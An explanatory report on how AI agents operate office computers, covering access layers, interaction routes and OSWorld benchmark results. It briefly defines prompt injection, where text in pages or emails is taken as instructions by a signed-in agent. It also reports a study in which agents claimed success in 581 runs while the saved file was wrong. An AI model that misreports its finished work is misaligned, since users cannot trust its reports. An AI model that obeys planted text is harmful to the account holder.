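# Can AI agents use ordinary office computers? Interfaces, permissions and the automation of office work

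## What does an AI agent need before it can do work on an office computer?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) inside a program that lets it take actions, see the results and continue until a task is done. Since October 2024, AI companies have offered agents that operate software much as an employee does. In this method, which the industry calls computer use, the model receives a picture of the screen and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Computer use matters for office work because most business software was built for people. Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) note in *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* that many office workflows have no programming interface, or run in desktop programs that a machine can observe only by looking at the screen.

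One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a test of agents on long everyday and professional tasks, is filing an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, use an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through a mailbox and a bank account, and get employee details from an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to notice it and ask.

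An AI agent starts without the things that an employee submitting a claim already has: an account on the computer, a password for the portal, a phone that receives the bank's security codes and a manager who expects the claim.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, passes on its actions and sets its limits. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model and harness together as the agent, which works on files, applications and records through interfaces, within its permissions.

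*Computer use tool*, a developer manual from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the cycle in detail. Suppose the user asks the agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends the model the request and a list of 17 available operations, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming. The model might return a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a request for a screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and sends the screenshot back. The model selects its next operation based on the screenshot, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model returns a response that requests no operation, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds, which the manual's sample code sets at ten.

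Current Claude models can also request several operations at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones (the typing goes into whatever field the click selected). It then reports which steps worked, which one failed and which it skipped, and the model makes a new plan. If developers want a person to approve important actions, Anthropic tells them to put that check before every operation, since one batch can complete a multistep action.

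If the harness shrinks a large screenshot before sending it to the model, it has to scale the model's coordinates back up, or the clicks will land in the wrong place. Claude also sometimes continues without checking that an action worked, so Anthropic recommends explicitly instructing it to take a new screenshot after each step and compare it with the intended result.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides the same cycle into perception, reasoning and action. The model prompts the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as entering login details or answering a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs.

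The model proposes a click and the harness performs it, but neither step gives the agent access rights. The click opens a file or submits a form only if the computer and the application allow it.

### Four layers of access

Any office task passes through the program's interface, the operating-system account, the sign-in to each application and the employer's policy.

The interface is the set of windows, buttons and fields through which a person uses a program. To work through it, an agent must be able to do things like tell the Submit button on a form from the Save Draft button beside it. Some interfaces are awkward for anyone. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that downloaded breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal for a doctor in Brazil. The portal had no button for saving a report as a PDF, so the software had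 to use the print option, and the titles in the exam list were so inconsistent that it had to check the text of the reports. Agents can use some programs in other ways, such as through a connector (a direct link to an application's functions) or the accessibility tree (the list of controls that an operating system offers to screen readers).

Windows and macOS run each program under an operating-system account and check what that account may do. A standard account can use installed programs and its own files, while an administrator account can change the whole system. Elevation temporarily grants administrator rights for one action. Most office workers know it as the box that asks for an administrator's password when they try to install a program such as a PDF editor. For individual files and folders, the system checks an access control list, which records which accounts may read, change or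 delete the item. For example, the list for a payroll folder on a shared drive can allow only the finance department to open it.

A harness, like any other program, normally has the rights of the account that started it. One of the test tasks that OpenAI published in January 2025 avoids the account's limits by giving the agent full access, which few IT departments would allow on a working machine. The prompt includes the computer's password, for use whenever the agent needs "sudo rights" (the Linux term for elevation). It also includes the password of an email account and an instruction not to ask for confirmation.

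An agent needs more than an account on the computer, because the expense portal, the mailbox and the bank each have their own sign-in. Authentication establishes who is acting, for example through a password or the six-digit code that a bank sends to a phone. Authorization determines what that person or program may do. Two colleagues might both be able to sign in to the expense portal, for example, but only one of them can approve claims. A user can share access without sharing a password by giving a program an access token, a revocable credential that opens part of an account. A scheduling app might hold a token that only lets it read a calendar.

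Schulz and colleagues used a simpler method. With the doctor's permission, their agent signed in with her own credentials, which the harness included in the agent's instructions for each patient. The sign-in never failed. Anthropic describes the same method for applications that need a login, but warns that it increases the danger of prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, email or document for an instruction. An agent that follows such text while signed in can do whatever the account can do.

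The employer's policy must also allow the work. A firm may forbid its staff to put client contracts into an outside AI service, even though their accounts can open both. On a managed computer, where the employer controls the settings, permitted programs and permissions, software enforces part of the policy, and the rest depends on people following it. The breast-scan project also needed more than a working password to justify letting an agent read the reports. The patients signed consent forms, and the team collected only the data it needed, in line with Brazilian data-protection law. It also switched off a feature of its browser-control software that by default sends task descriptions to the software's maintainer.

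Many agents run in a sandbox or a virtual machine instead of on the employee's computer. A sandbox is an environment where a program can reach only the files and connections that someone has made available. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and accounts. Anthropic tells developers to run computer use in an isolated environment, and its sample version includes a Linux desktop with the Firefox browser and the LibreOffice office suite. Isolation limits the damage from a mistake, but it also leaves out most of what makes an office computer useful. An agent with full administrator rights over a virtual machine may still be unable to open the payroll folder until somebody copies the files in or signs the agent in to the right account.

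### From fixed scripts to desktop agents

Companies automated office software long before language models could. Packt's *How it all started* traces robotic process automation (RPA) to the 1990s and 2000s, when developers needed to test programs by clicking through them automatically. Their tools recorded a person's actions and played them back. Related "screen scraping" tools pulled data from one application for use in another. In RPA, a specialist turns a whole office routine into fixed rules that a software "bot" follows.

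The rules are expensive to write and often stop working when the software changes. Wornow and colleagues interviewed managers at two organisations that had tried RPA, and the figures here come from those managers. One organisation, a large company, paid a vendor $150,000 and consultants another $100,000 to automate one invoice workflow, and waited over 12 months for the bot to go live. The bot was 60% accurate at first and took six more months to reach 95%. Five people working with it could then do what had taken twenty, but the company declined to extend RPA to other work because the process had been so painful. At the other organisation, a hospital, quarterly updates to the health-record system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the bot, which saved about a fifth of one employee's time.

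Signing in was also a problem for RPA. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warned that operators had to store any passwords in plain or recoverable form, where anyone with access to the RPA system could retrieve them.

An agent needs no script, only instructions, and the saving in preparation can be large. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared the RPA product UiPath with Claude Sonnet 4, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken. On an invoice task the script took 20 seconds and succeeded in all ten runs, while the agent took about 203 seconds and succeeded in six. But the agent was ready after some 15 minutes of writing instructions, against four hours for the script. (About two of those hours went on learning a tool and correcting the developer's own error, so the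 true difference is probably smaller.)

A script was still much faster than an agent in the study by Schulz and colleagues, published in November 2026. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The test favoured the script in two ways. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by then old model, and the portal's layout never changed, so the script was not tested against the kind of change that broke the hospital's bot.

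Computer use in the present sense became available to the public on October 22, 2024, when Anthropic opened a beta test to developers. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", with particular trouble in scrolling, dragging and zooming. The programmer Simon Willison identified the technical advance as the model's ability to give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use on real operating systems, and 22% when allowed more steps.

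OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025. Its computer-using agent scored 38.1% on the same test, where people score 72.4%. The agent powered Operator, a service that carried out tasks on websites for Pro subscribers in the United States. By mid-2026, according to *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of the original test.

In 2026, companies brought agents to users' own desktops, with very different amounts of access. Claude Cowork launched in January, at first only for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). According to Anthropic's *Cowork*, it can read, edit and create files, but only in folders that the user has opened to it; a Windows version followed in February. OpenAI gave Codex, which it had built for programmers, much broader access. In April, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything*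 (2026) announced that Codex could use all the applications on a Mac by "seeing, clicking, and typing with its own cursor" while the user worked in other programs.

Google's *Now available* (2026) introduced the Gemini app for the Mac in April as an assistant that users open with a keyboard shortcut. At that point the company's agent, Gemini Spark, still worked through a remote browser and a computer in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Spark rolling out to macOS app for local tasks, automation*. Spark came to the Mac app in July. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) describes an arrangement close to Cowork's, in which users link the folders that Spark may see and can unlink them at any time. The GitHub Copilot app, which GitHub (2026) released for macOS, Windows and Linux in June, is a software development tool whose agents work on code,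 in a terminal and in a browser.

### Ability and access

In September 2026 OpenAI made computer use a headline feature of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could work through spreadsheets and forms "often at superhuman speed". Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that computer use was still not a mainstream part of most people's work on a computer.

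An AI agent needs the ability to do the task, access to the computer and application, and the employer's permission. Failures of ability and access are easy to confuse because either can leave the work unfinished. The agent that Schulz and colleagues built had the doctor's password but still missed five of the 142 reports it should have collected, which is a failure of ability. An agent preparing an expense claim might read every receipt correctly but be unable to continue without the code on the employee's phone. A better model would probably find more of the reports, but the employee, the bank and the employer decide whether an agent may have the code.

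## By what routes can an agent operate a program made for people?

Suppose an employee asks an agent to change cell C7 in a budget workbook from 4,200 to 4,800 and save the file. The agent can work from screenshots, clicking the cell, typing the new number and pressing Ctrl+S as a person would. It can also find the cell in the accessibility tree, change the file with a command, or call a function through a connector. These routes differ in what the agent can see, what permission it needs and what tends to go wrong. An agent with access to several of them often switches between them during a task.

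### Screenshots, mouse and keyboard

To change the budget using screenshots, the model has to find cell C7 in the image and give the coordinates of a point inside it. The harness clicks there, types 4800, presses Enter and then Ctrl+S, and sends the model a new screenshot. In the tests for *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude models requested such actions through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, while the others wrote Python for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. The harness also paused for three seconds after every action, which adds up to 15 minutes over 300 actions.

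The advantage of this route is that it needs no special support from the spreadsheet program. The harness needs only the operating system's permission to capture the screen and control the mouse and keyboard (on a Mac, the user grants these under Screen Recording and Accessibility). But that permission is broad, since a screenshot of the whole desktop includes any private message on the screen as well as the workbook.

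An agent can fail most obviously by clicking in the wrong place. If it clicks one row too low in a spreadsheet, it enters a figure meant for cell C7 in C8, and no error message appears. Researchers use the term grounding for matching an intended action to the right place or control on the screen, and a common test of it is ScreenSpot-Pro. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) describes the test as 1,581 instructions across 23 professional desktop programs, each paired with one control. The model gets a single screenshot and an instruction, and has to locate the control.

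According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, up from 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of missed targets fell from nearly one in four to about one in fourteen. Part of that gain was catching up with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 87.3% in the same comparison.

Small error rates matter because office tasks take many clicks. If each click independently had a 7.3% chance of missing, ten clicks would all hit their targets about 47% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, they would all hit about 7% of the time. Agents should do better in real work because they can look again and correct a miss, and an ordinary Submit button is probably easier to hit than a small icon in a design program.

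ScreenSpot-Pro ends once the model has pointed at something, so it doesn't measure whether the model would choose the right kind of click. Pillai and colleagues point out that a model can find the correct spot and still confuse a left click with a right click, or selecting something with editing it. In the budget workbook, clicking C7 once and typing replaces the old number, but double-clicking opens the cell for editing, so typing may add the new digits beside the old ones.

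The test also does not compare the screen before and after an action. A screenshot may not show what is on the clipboard, whether a program has frozen or whether a file on the disk has changed. A saved and an unsaved document can differ on screen by one character in the title bar. An agent may see that C7 now reads 4,800 and wrongly conclude that it has finished before the document is saved. The screenshot may also be out of date if the program was still redrawing its window when the harness took the picture.

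To measure this weakness, Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing office work on Linux and gave eight families of models three screenshots in shuffled order. The models had to put them back in sequence and leave out any that came from a different recording. When all three belonged together, the best result was 65.1%, against about 8% for guessing. Some models repeated the order they had been given. In a second task, the models saw the screen just before and just after one action and had to identify the action. The best score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for clicks but 0.76 for drags. The study dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, but it shows that a model can be good at finding buttons and still misread what has just happened.

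### The accessibility tree

The accessibility tree lists each control in a window with its type, name, current value and the actions it accepts, so that a screen reader can describe the control aloud to a blind user. An agent using the tree receives this information as text, such as an entry for an editable cell named C7 with the value 4,200. It replies with an instruction to set that cell's value to 4,800, then finds the Save command in the same way and activates it. The agent needs no coordinates, so it cannot select the row below by clicking a few pixels too low.

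The harness needs permission to read and control other programs, much as a screen reader does. It also depends on how well the program's developers labelled its controls. If they gave a button an icon but no name, the tree may describe it only as "button", and the agent has to guess what it does. GitHub's *Building a general-purpose accessibility agent* warns that organisations will be at a disadvantage if they have not already found and fixed such problems, because language-model agents can now read and act on the tree. A company should have added these labels for its blind customers and staff anyway, and they also affect how well an agent can use its software.

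Some programs draw their own controls without describing them to the operating system, so the controls are missing from the tree. With a remote desktop, the employee sees a full set of office programs, but the local computer may have only video of them, so its tree contains one large window with nothing inside. A spreadsheet's tree can be too large to send in full, since an Excel worksheet has room for more than 17 billion cells, so the harness has to choose which part to send.

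An agent can fill many of these gaps by using the tree and the screenshot together. The computer-use mode that GitHub (2026) added to its Copilot agents in October reads both the content an application makes accessible and what is visible on the screen.

### Commands and direct file editing

A command line is a text window in which the user types instructions to the computer. An agent with a command line receives text, such as a list of files or an error message, and sends commands or short programs. It can change the budget without opening a spreadsheet program, because an Excel workbook is a compressed bundle of text files. A few lines of Python can open the workbook, set C7 to 4800 and save it.

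The harness must let the agent run commands, and the operating-system account must have permission to change the file. The agent does not need to see the screen or control the mouse.

The script makes different mistakes from an agent that clicks. If the employee has the workbook open in Excel, Windows will normally stop the script from overwriting it. On a system that allows the change, the employee's next save may erase it. The script also does not recalculate the workbook, so a total that depends on C7 can stay wrong or blank until a spreadsheet program opens the file. Some Python libraries drop unsupported pictures or shapes, and the employee may not notice until later.

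Employees also find it harder to follow what an agent is doing when it works through commands. The assistant in *ClawGUI* (2026) uses commands where a program supports them and the screen everywhere else. *ClawGUI* favors commands for their speed, since one command can replace a long series of clicks, but lists as a drawback that users cannot watch the work or step in.

### How much of the work needs the screen?

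Bowen Wang's *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports an experiment from May. Wang gave the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test designed for agents that use the screen, to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both work mainly through the command line, and Wang added no special means of controlling the screen.

Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, completed 49.9%. The same models had scored 78.7% and 78.0% as screen agents. After an audit of the results, Wang revised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. Even before the revision, the coding agents completed about half of a well-known test of computer use without the interface it was meant to test. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of skill with a mouse unless the testers report which routes the agent took.

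Wang's tasks came from a test made for the screen, so they do not compare the two routes fairly. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a fair comparison, with 440 tasks in 18 programs. It gave screen agents and command agents the same goals, starting files and final checks. The screen agents could not run code. The command agents could not edit files directly and had to use ready-made commands from CLI-Anything, a project that creates command lines for desktop programs. These restrictions rule out the Python shortcut for the budget workbook.

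The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command agent passed 48.2% even though it ran the newer GPT-5.5. On spreadsheet tasks, the best screen agent scored 63.9% and the best command agent 47.2%. But the command agents had an incomplete set of tools, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. They already knew what the checks required, so that figure is an upper limit for the method rather than a result a company should expect.

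Zhou and colleagues also examined 80 failures from the best agent of each kind. They traced 93.8% of the command-using agent's failures to commands that were missing or did not behave as described. Defaults caused a smaller difficulty. When a person adds an object through a menu, the program names it automatically, but an agent using commands may have to supply the name and can easily choose one the program would not have used.

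Among the screen failures, 38.7% came from not finding the right menu, setting or control. The other 61.3% came from procedural errors, such as doing steps in the wrong order, stopping early or leaving a confirmation box unanswered. The rise in ScreenSpot-Pro scores since then is relevant mostly to failures to find a control, and only to some of those, because an agent cannot click a setting in a menu it never opens.

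Commands are much faster than the screen when they work. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ways on 343 tasks that suited either route. The model took an average of 141 seconds per task with commands and scripts, and 622 seconds through the screen. GPT-5.4 took 288 seconds through the screen and passed 75.2% of the tasks. Both screen agents passed more tasks than the command agent, although this time the command agent could write its own scripts.

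An agent can do better with both routes than with only one. *CUA-Universe* (2026) trained an agent to combine them and tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks, excluding those that involved several applications or the operating system. The agent solved 41 more tasks overall with the screen and a command line than with the screen alone, a gain of about 17 percentage points.

Agents that can choose between routes choose very differently. In OSWORLD 2.0 the agents saw only screenshots, yet terminal commands made up about a quarter of their actions, almost as large a share as clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations or calls to an application's functions. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on those methods and 37% on the screen.

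The researchers ran each model only once and present these figures as a description of the models' habits, without claiming that one style caused better results. They found that GPT-5.5 was strong when the information was available in structured form, and weaker when a requirement appeared only in the visible workflow. Opus 4.7 was more reliable in the second case. Such a requirement might be a spending limit that an expense portal warns about only after someone types an amount into the form, so an agent that sends the amount straight to the portal's database would never see the warning.

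Agents that wavered between the two styles did worst. MiniMax M3, which wavered most, scored zero on 45% of its runs, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus 4.7. The researchers treat wavering as a separate cause of failure. But MiniMax M3 was also a weaker model, and a model that cannot do a task will probably try one approach after another.

*Computer use is far from solved*, a July 2026 essay by the start-up Steelman Labs, criticizes this tendency to avoid the interface. It argues that agents use huge amounts of computation to work around clicks, and that what they learn this way does not carry over to real work on the screen. The workaround is fine for an employer who just wants the right number in cell C7. The objection matters more for software that has no usable files or commands. It also matters on an office computer where the IT department has blocked the command line, because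 an agent that did well in a test with a terminal may do worse there, even with the same model.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector usually uses an API (application programming interface), the set of functions that a program offers to other programs. Developers once had to write a separate link between each AI product and each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides a common format, so one connector can serve many agents.

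In MCP, the connector runs as a small program called a server. The harness gets a list of tools from the server, with their names, descriptions and required inputs, and passes it to the model. For the budget, the model might choose a tool called "update cell" and supply the name of the workbook, the cell and the value 4800. The server makes the change and returns a confirmation or an error message. Some connectors save the change immediately, while others need a second call to save the file.

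A user or administrator has to enable the connector. For an online service, the connector usually also needs an access token, which might let the agent change only a single workbook. Such narrow limits are hard to set when the agent works through the screen, where it can generally click anything the user could.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the Windows On-Device Registry, a central place on the computer where developers can register connectors, which are MCP servers that link agents to applications and system tools. Agents use the registry to find connectors, and Windows controls which ones each agent may use. Windows asks the user for permission, and the user can turn on the connectors an agent needs from that agent's settings page. By default, connectors run in a separate space that keeps the agent's activity apart from the user's. In December 2025 this was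 still an experimental preview, off until an administrator turned it on.

A connector's main weakness is that it can do only what its developer included. A spreadsheet connector might let an agent change cells but not update a chart, so an agent with no other route has to leave the chart as it is. If a tool's description is vague, the model may choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong inputs. The software company can also restrict a connector or decline to offer one.

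### Should software have an interface for agents?

One response to all these difficulties is to redesign the interface. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) argues that existing software makes even capable agents do unnecessary work. Screens are designed for users who can see and interpret them, and programming tools are designed for developers with time to read the documentation, so neither suits a language model well.

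Wu and colleagues used old versions of software as a natural experiment to find out which features of an interface help agents. Developers change a program's interface over the years, while much of what the program can do stays the same. The researchers wrote or collected 255 tasks for six desktop programs and ran the same agents on four releases of each. They left out any task that one of the releases could not perform at all. The agents worked through code, using the functions that each program provides for developers.

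In all 12 combinations of two models and the six programs, the newest release gave better results than the oldest. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate rose from 33% to 65% in the mapping program QGIS and from 33% to 52% in Impress, LibreOffice's presentation program.

For example, in one QGIS task the agent had to colour a map of countries by economic output, using ranges of equal width. In the old release, it had to build eleven ranges through a long chain of poorly documented functions, and it failed after 33 rounds and 662,000 tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). The new release had a single function that needed only the width of a range, and the same agent finished in 11 rounds with 36,000 tokens.

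Wu and colleagues identify three useful properties from their study of the runs. Discoverability means that an agent can easily find out what the program can do and how to ask for it. Good granularity means that each operation matches something a user wants, such as a finished map legend, so that the agent does not have to assemble it from dozens of small steps. Observability means that the agent can read back what it has changed. Newer releases often improved discoverability and granularity, but observability remained a problem. QGIS, for example, has a function that sets the angle of a map symbol but no equally direct one for checking it.

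The researchers then built ANIS, which creates an interface for agents from a program already installed on a computer. ANIS first collects the operations it can find in the running program, including those in its menus. It turns each one into a command, tries the command, saves the file and reopens it. It keeps the command only if the change is still there. Where possible, it adds a matching command to read the result. A spreadsheet, for example, would get one command to set a cell and another to read it. Building the interface took 17 to 36 hours per program.

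Later, ANIS looks for sequences of commands that recur in at least three requests and serve the same purpose, and combines each sequence into one command. In QGIS, it combined five steps into a command that lays out a printed map with its legend, scale and title.

Wu and colleagues tested the result on 368 tasks in eight programs, including Calc, the LibreOffice spreadsheet, which they had kept out of the development work. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the results with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

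| Interface | All eight programs | Calc | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own functions for developers | 68.5% | 59.2% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 6.6% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, single commands | 72.3% | 63.2% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with larger commands added | 74.5% | 68.4% | 21,200 |

The saving in tokens is more impressive than the gain in success. ANIS cut the model's token use by about three quarters, which should make agents considerably cheaper to run. In Calc, the agent solved seven more of the 76 tasks with the better interface than with the program's own functions. Missing commands caused nearly all of CLI-Anything's failures, and they also explain its poor results in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

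When Wu and colleagues told the agent not to use the commands for reading back and checking its work, its success rate with the single commands fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. But in the earlier experiment, they found 581 runs in which the agent reported success although the saved file was wrong, and it had made some kind of check in most of these.

The generated interface was worse than the original in two programs. In FreeCAD, which engineers use to design parts, the success rate fell from 96.8% to 77.4%, partly because ANIS had discarded operations that work only after other steps. Results were also slightly worse in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The study compared ANIS only with other ways of working through code, so it does not show how ANIS compares with a strong screen agent.

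A larger obstacle in offices is that ANIS needs to build on functions that other programs can call, or something similar. All eight programs are open-source software with such functions, but an old claims system or a supplier's web portal may provide nothing suitable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that most desktop applications have no general-purpose command line, and that the command lines that do exist often do little more than import and export files.

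In October 2026, GitHub gave this gap as a reason for Copilot's computer-use mode. Copilot's users are mostly programmers, who already have command lines and connectors for much of their work, but GitHub also wanted it to handle older software and graphical programs that have no API, command line or MCP connection. In GitHub's demonstration, the agent works through an expense report in a web browser. Copilot asks for approval before it controls an application, and an organisation can switch the feature off.

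OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further in September, when he spoke to Ben Thompson in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). According to a summary by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he described the previous two years as an era of connectors, when somebody had to write a link for every program and agents couldn't reach software without an API. He presented GPT-6 Astra's computer use as close to a universal connector. Brockman was promoting a new product, but his basic point is sound. A sufficiently capable agent can use any program that a person can use through a screen. Brockman added that companies would still need ways to supervise agents and track what they do.

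An employer could reasonably choose any of the four routes for the budget workbook. For a twenty-year-old claims program with unlabelled buttons and no connector, the screen may be the only route. To use that route, the employer has to let the agent see and control whatever is open on the screen, which gives it much more access than a token for one workbook would.

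## How well do agents perform on real operating systems?

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Its 369 tasks run on a real operating system, mostly Ubuntu (a version of Linux), in programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program and the LibreOffice suite. By August 2026 the best models were finishing more of the tasks than the people the researchers had tested. But when OSWorld 2.0, a successor with much longer tasks, launched in June 2026, the best agent finished only about one in five.

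### How OSWorld works

Before each task, the test software restores a virtual machine to a saved state, so every agent starts from the same desktop. It then copies in the files and opens the programs the task needs. The agent receives an instruction in everyday language and works until it reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit.

Afterwards, a script inspects the machine. In one task, the user wants to remove any tracking data that Amazon has saved. The script checks Chrome's stored cookies, and the agent passes only if none from Amazon remain. An agent that leaves one behind gets the same score as an agent that does nothing. The script doesn't check how the agent did the work, which is why the coding agents in Wang's experiment could pass so many of these tasks without special tools for controlling the screen.

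The tasks are short. They take people about two minutes at the median, and few involve more than one or two programs.

### From 12% to 86%

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree, finished 12.24% of the tasks, while people finished 72.36%. The version of GPT-4 that could process images finished only about 5% when given screenshots alone. The people were computer science students who had not seen the tasks before, so their score is closer to a competent newcomer's than to that of an office worker who uses the software every day.

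Some of the original tasks were faulty. A task can become impossible if a website changes, for example, and a script can reject a correct answer because of how the agent formatted it. In July 2025 the OSWorld team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which according to gentic.news fixed more than 300 such problems. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the team's official results. These are some of the best scores over time for models that worked only from screenshots and did not run code:

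| Date of result | Model | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, from H Company | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable. OpenAI reported that its first computer-using agent scored 38.1% on the original test, but the agent scored no more than 31.3% in the official results for the corrected version. The human score of 72.36% also comes from the original tasks, and people might do better now that the faults are fixed.

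A model's score depends heavily on how many steps it can take and which harness it runs in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 42.9% of the tasks when it could take 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that also let it run code. Another harness that lets the model run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, has the highest score on the August list, 90.2%.

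Simular, a company that builds computer-use agents, raised its GPT-5 agent's score from 62.6% to 69.9% by having it attempt each task ten times and keeping the attempt that looked best. This method would be hard to copy in an office. A tester can reset a virtual machine after each attempt, but an employee's agent can't submit an expense claim ten times and keep only the best submission.

By mid-2026, scores on OSWorld-Verified had stopped rising much. In a table of company results from June, R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and the newer Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, although Fable 5 scored higher on the coding tests in the same table. Most entries on the official list come from a single run, and one percentage point is fewer than four tasks. The benchmark can therefore no longer separate the best models, and a score of 86% mainly means that a model can handle short, self-contained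 jobs in familiar programs.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* replaces the two-minute jobs with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Nearly 70% take more than an hour. Tasks involve an average of 2.4 applications or websites, and the agent has to carry information between them. The researchers run their own copies of 31 web services, including a bank, a mailbox and a team chat, so the real services can't block the agent.

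About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each kind of work from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. The researchers also interviewed professionals, but the interviews were expensive and produced few tasks. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the test. The rest includes engineering, personal services, business, finance and administration, so ordinary office jobs are only part of what the test covers.

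The expense claim described earlier is difficult because its steps depend on each other. The agent has to apply the account codes and upload rules in the company's guide to receipts in the mailbox and travel charges in the bank account. It also has to work out where to find the personal details, which are in the earlier report but aren't mentioned in the instruction.

If the agent has a question about the records, it has to guess the answer unless it asks the user, played by another language model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

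The researchers score each task by checking the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints, such as whether a field contains the right amount. They report binary completion, which is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed per task, with some checkpoints counting more than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses binary completion, the stricter measure, in its chart.

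Scripts do most of the checking. An AI judge handles judgments such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these account for 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible. The researchers also looked for loopholes, such as a check that would accept a driving route when the user had asked for a walking route.

These were the main results at launch, with a limit of 500 steps. Only the first three agents could send more than one action at a time.

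| Model | Tasks finished | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% includes its finished tasks, which each count as 100%, so the unfinished ones must have averaged about 43%. An employee who took over an unfinished task would typically find more than half of the credit still missing and would have no list of what was wrong.

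Including failed attempts, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 for each task it completed, since each attempt cost $72 and 20.6% succeeded. Opus 4.7 cost about $185 per completed task and GPT-5.5 about $196. Someone would also have to check every attempt to find the successful ones. An employee takes about an hour and a half to do such a task, so none of these agents clearly saved money.

Additional computation brought diminishing returns. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks with 37,000 tokens of output each, and giving it more steps did not raise that figure. Opus 4.7 needed about 150,000 tokens per task to reach 18.2%, and Opus 4.8 needed about 225,000 to reach its best result. Yet GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score. The extra tokens seem to have helped Opus 4.7 pass the last few checkpoints on some tasks, turning an unfinished claim, for example, into one that the employee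 can submit.

### Long tasks and easy tasks

Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models finished any longer task. A long task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake, and under binary completion one mistake is enough to fail.

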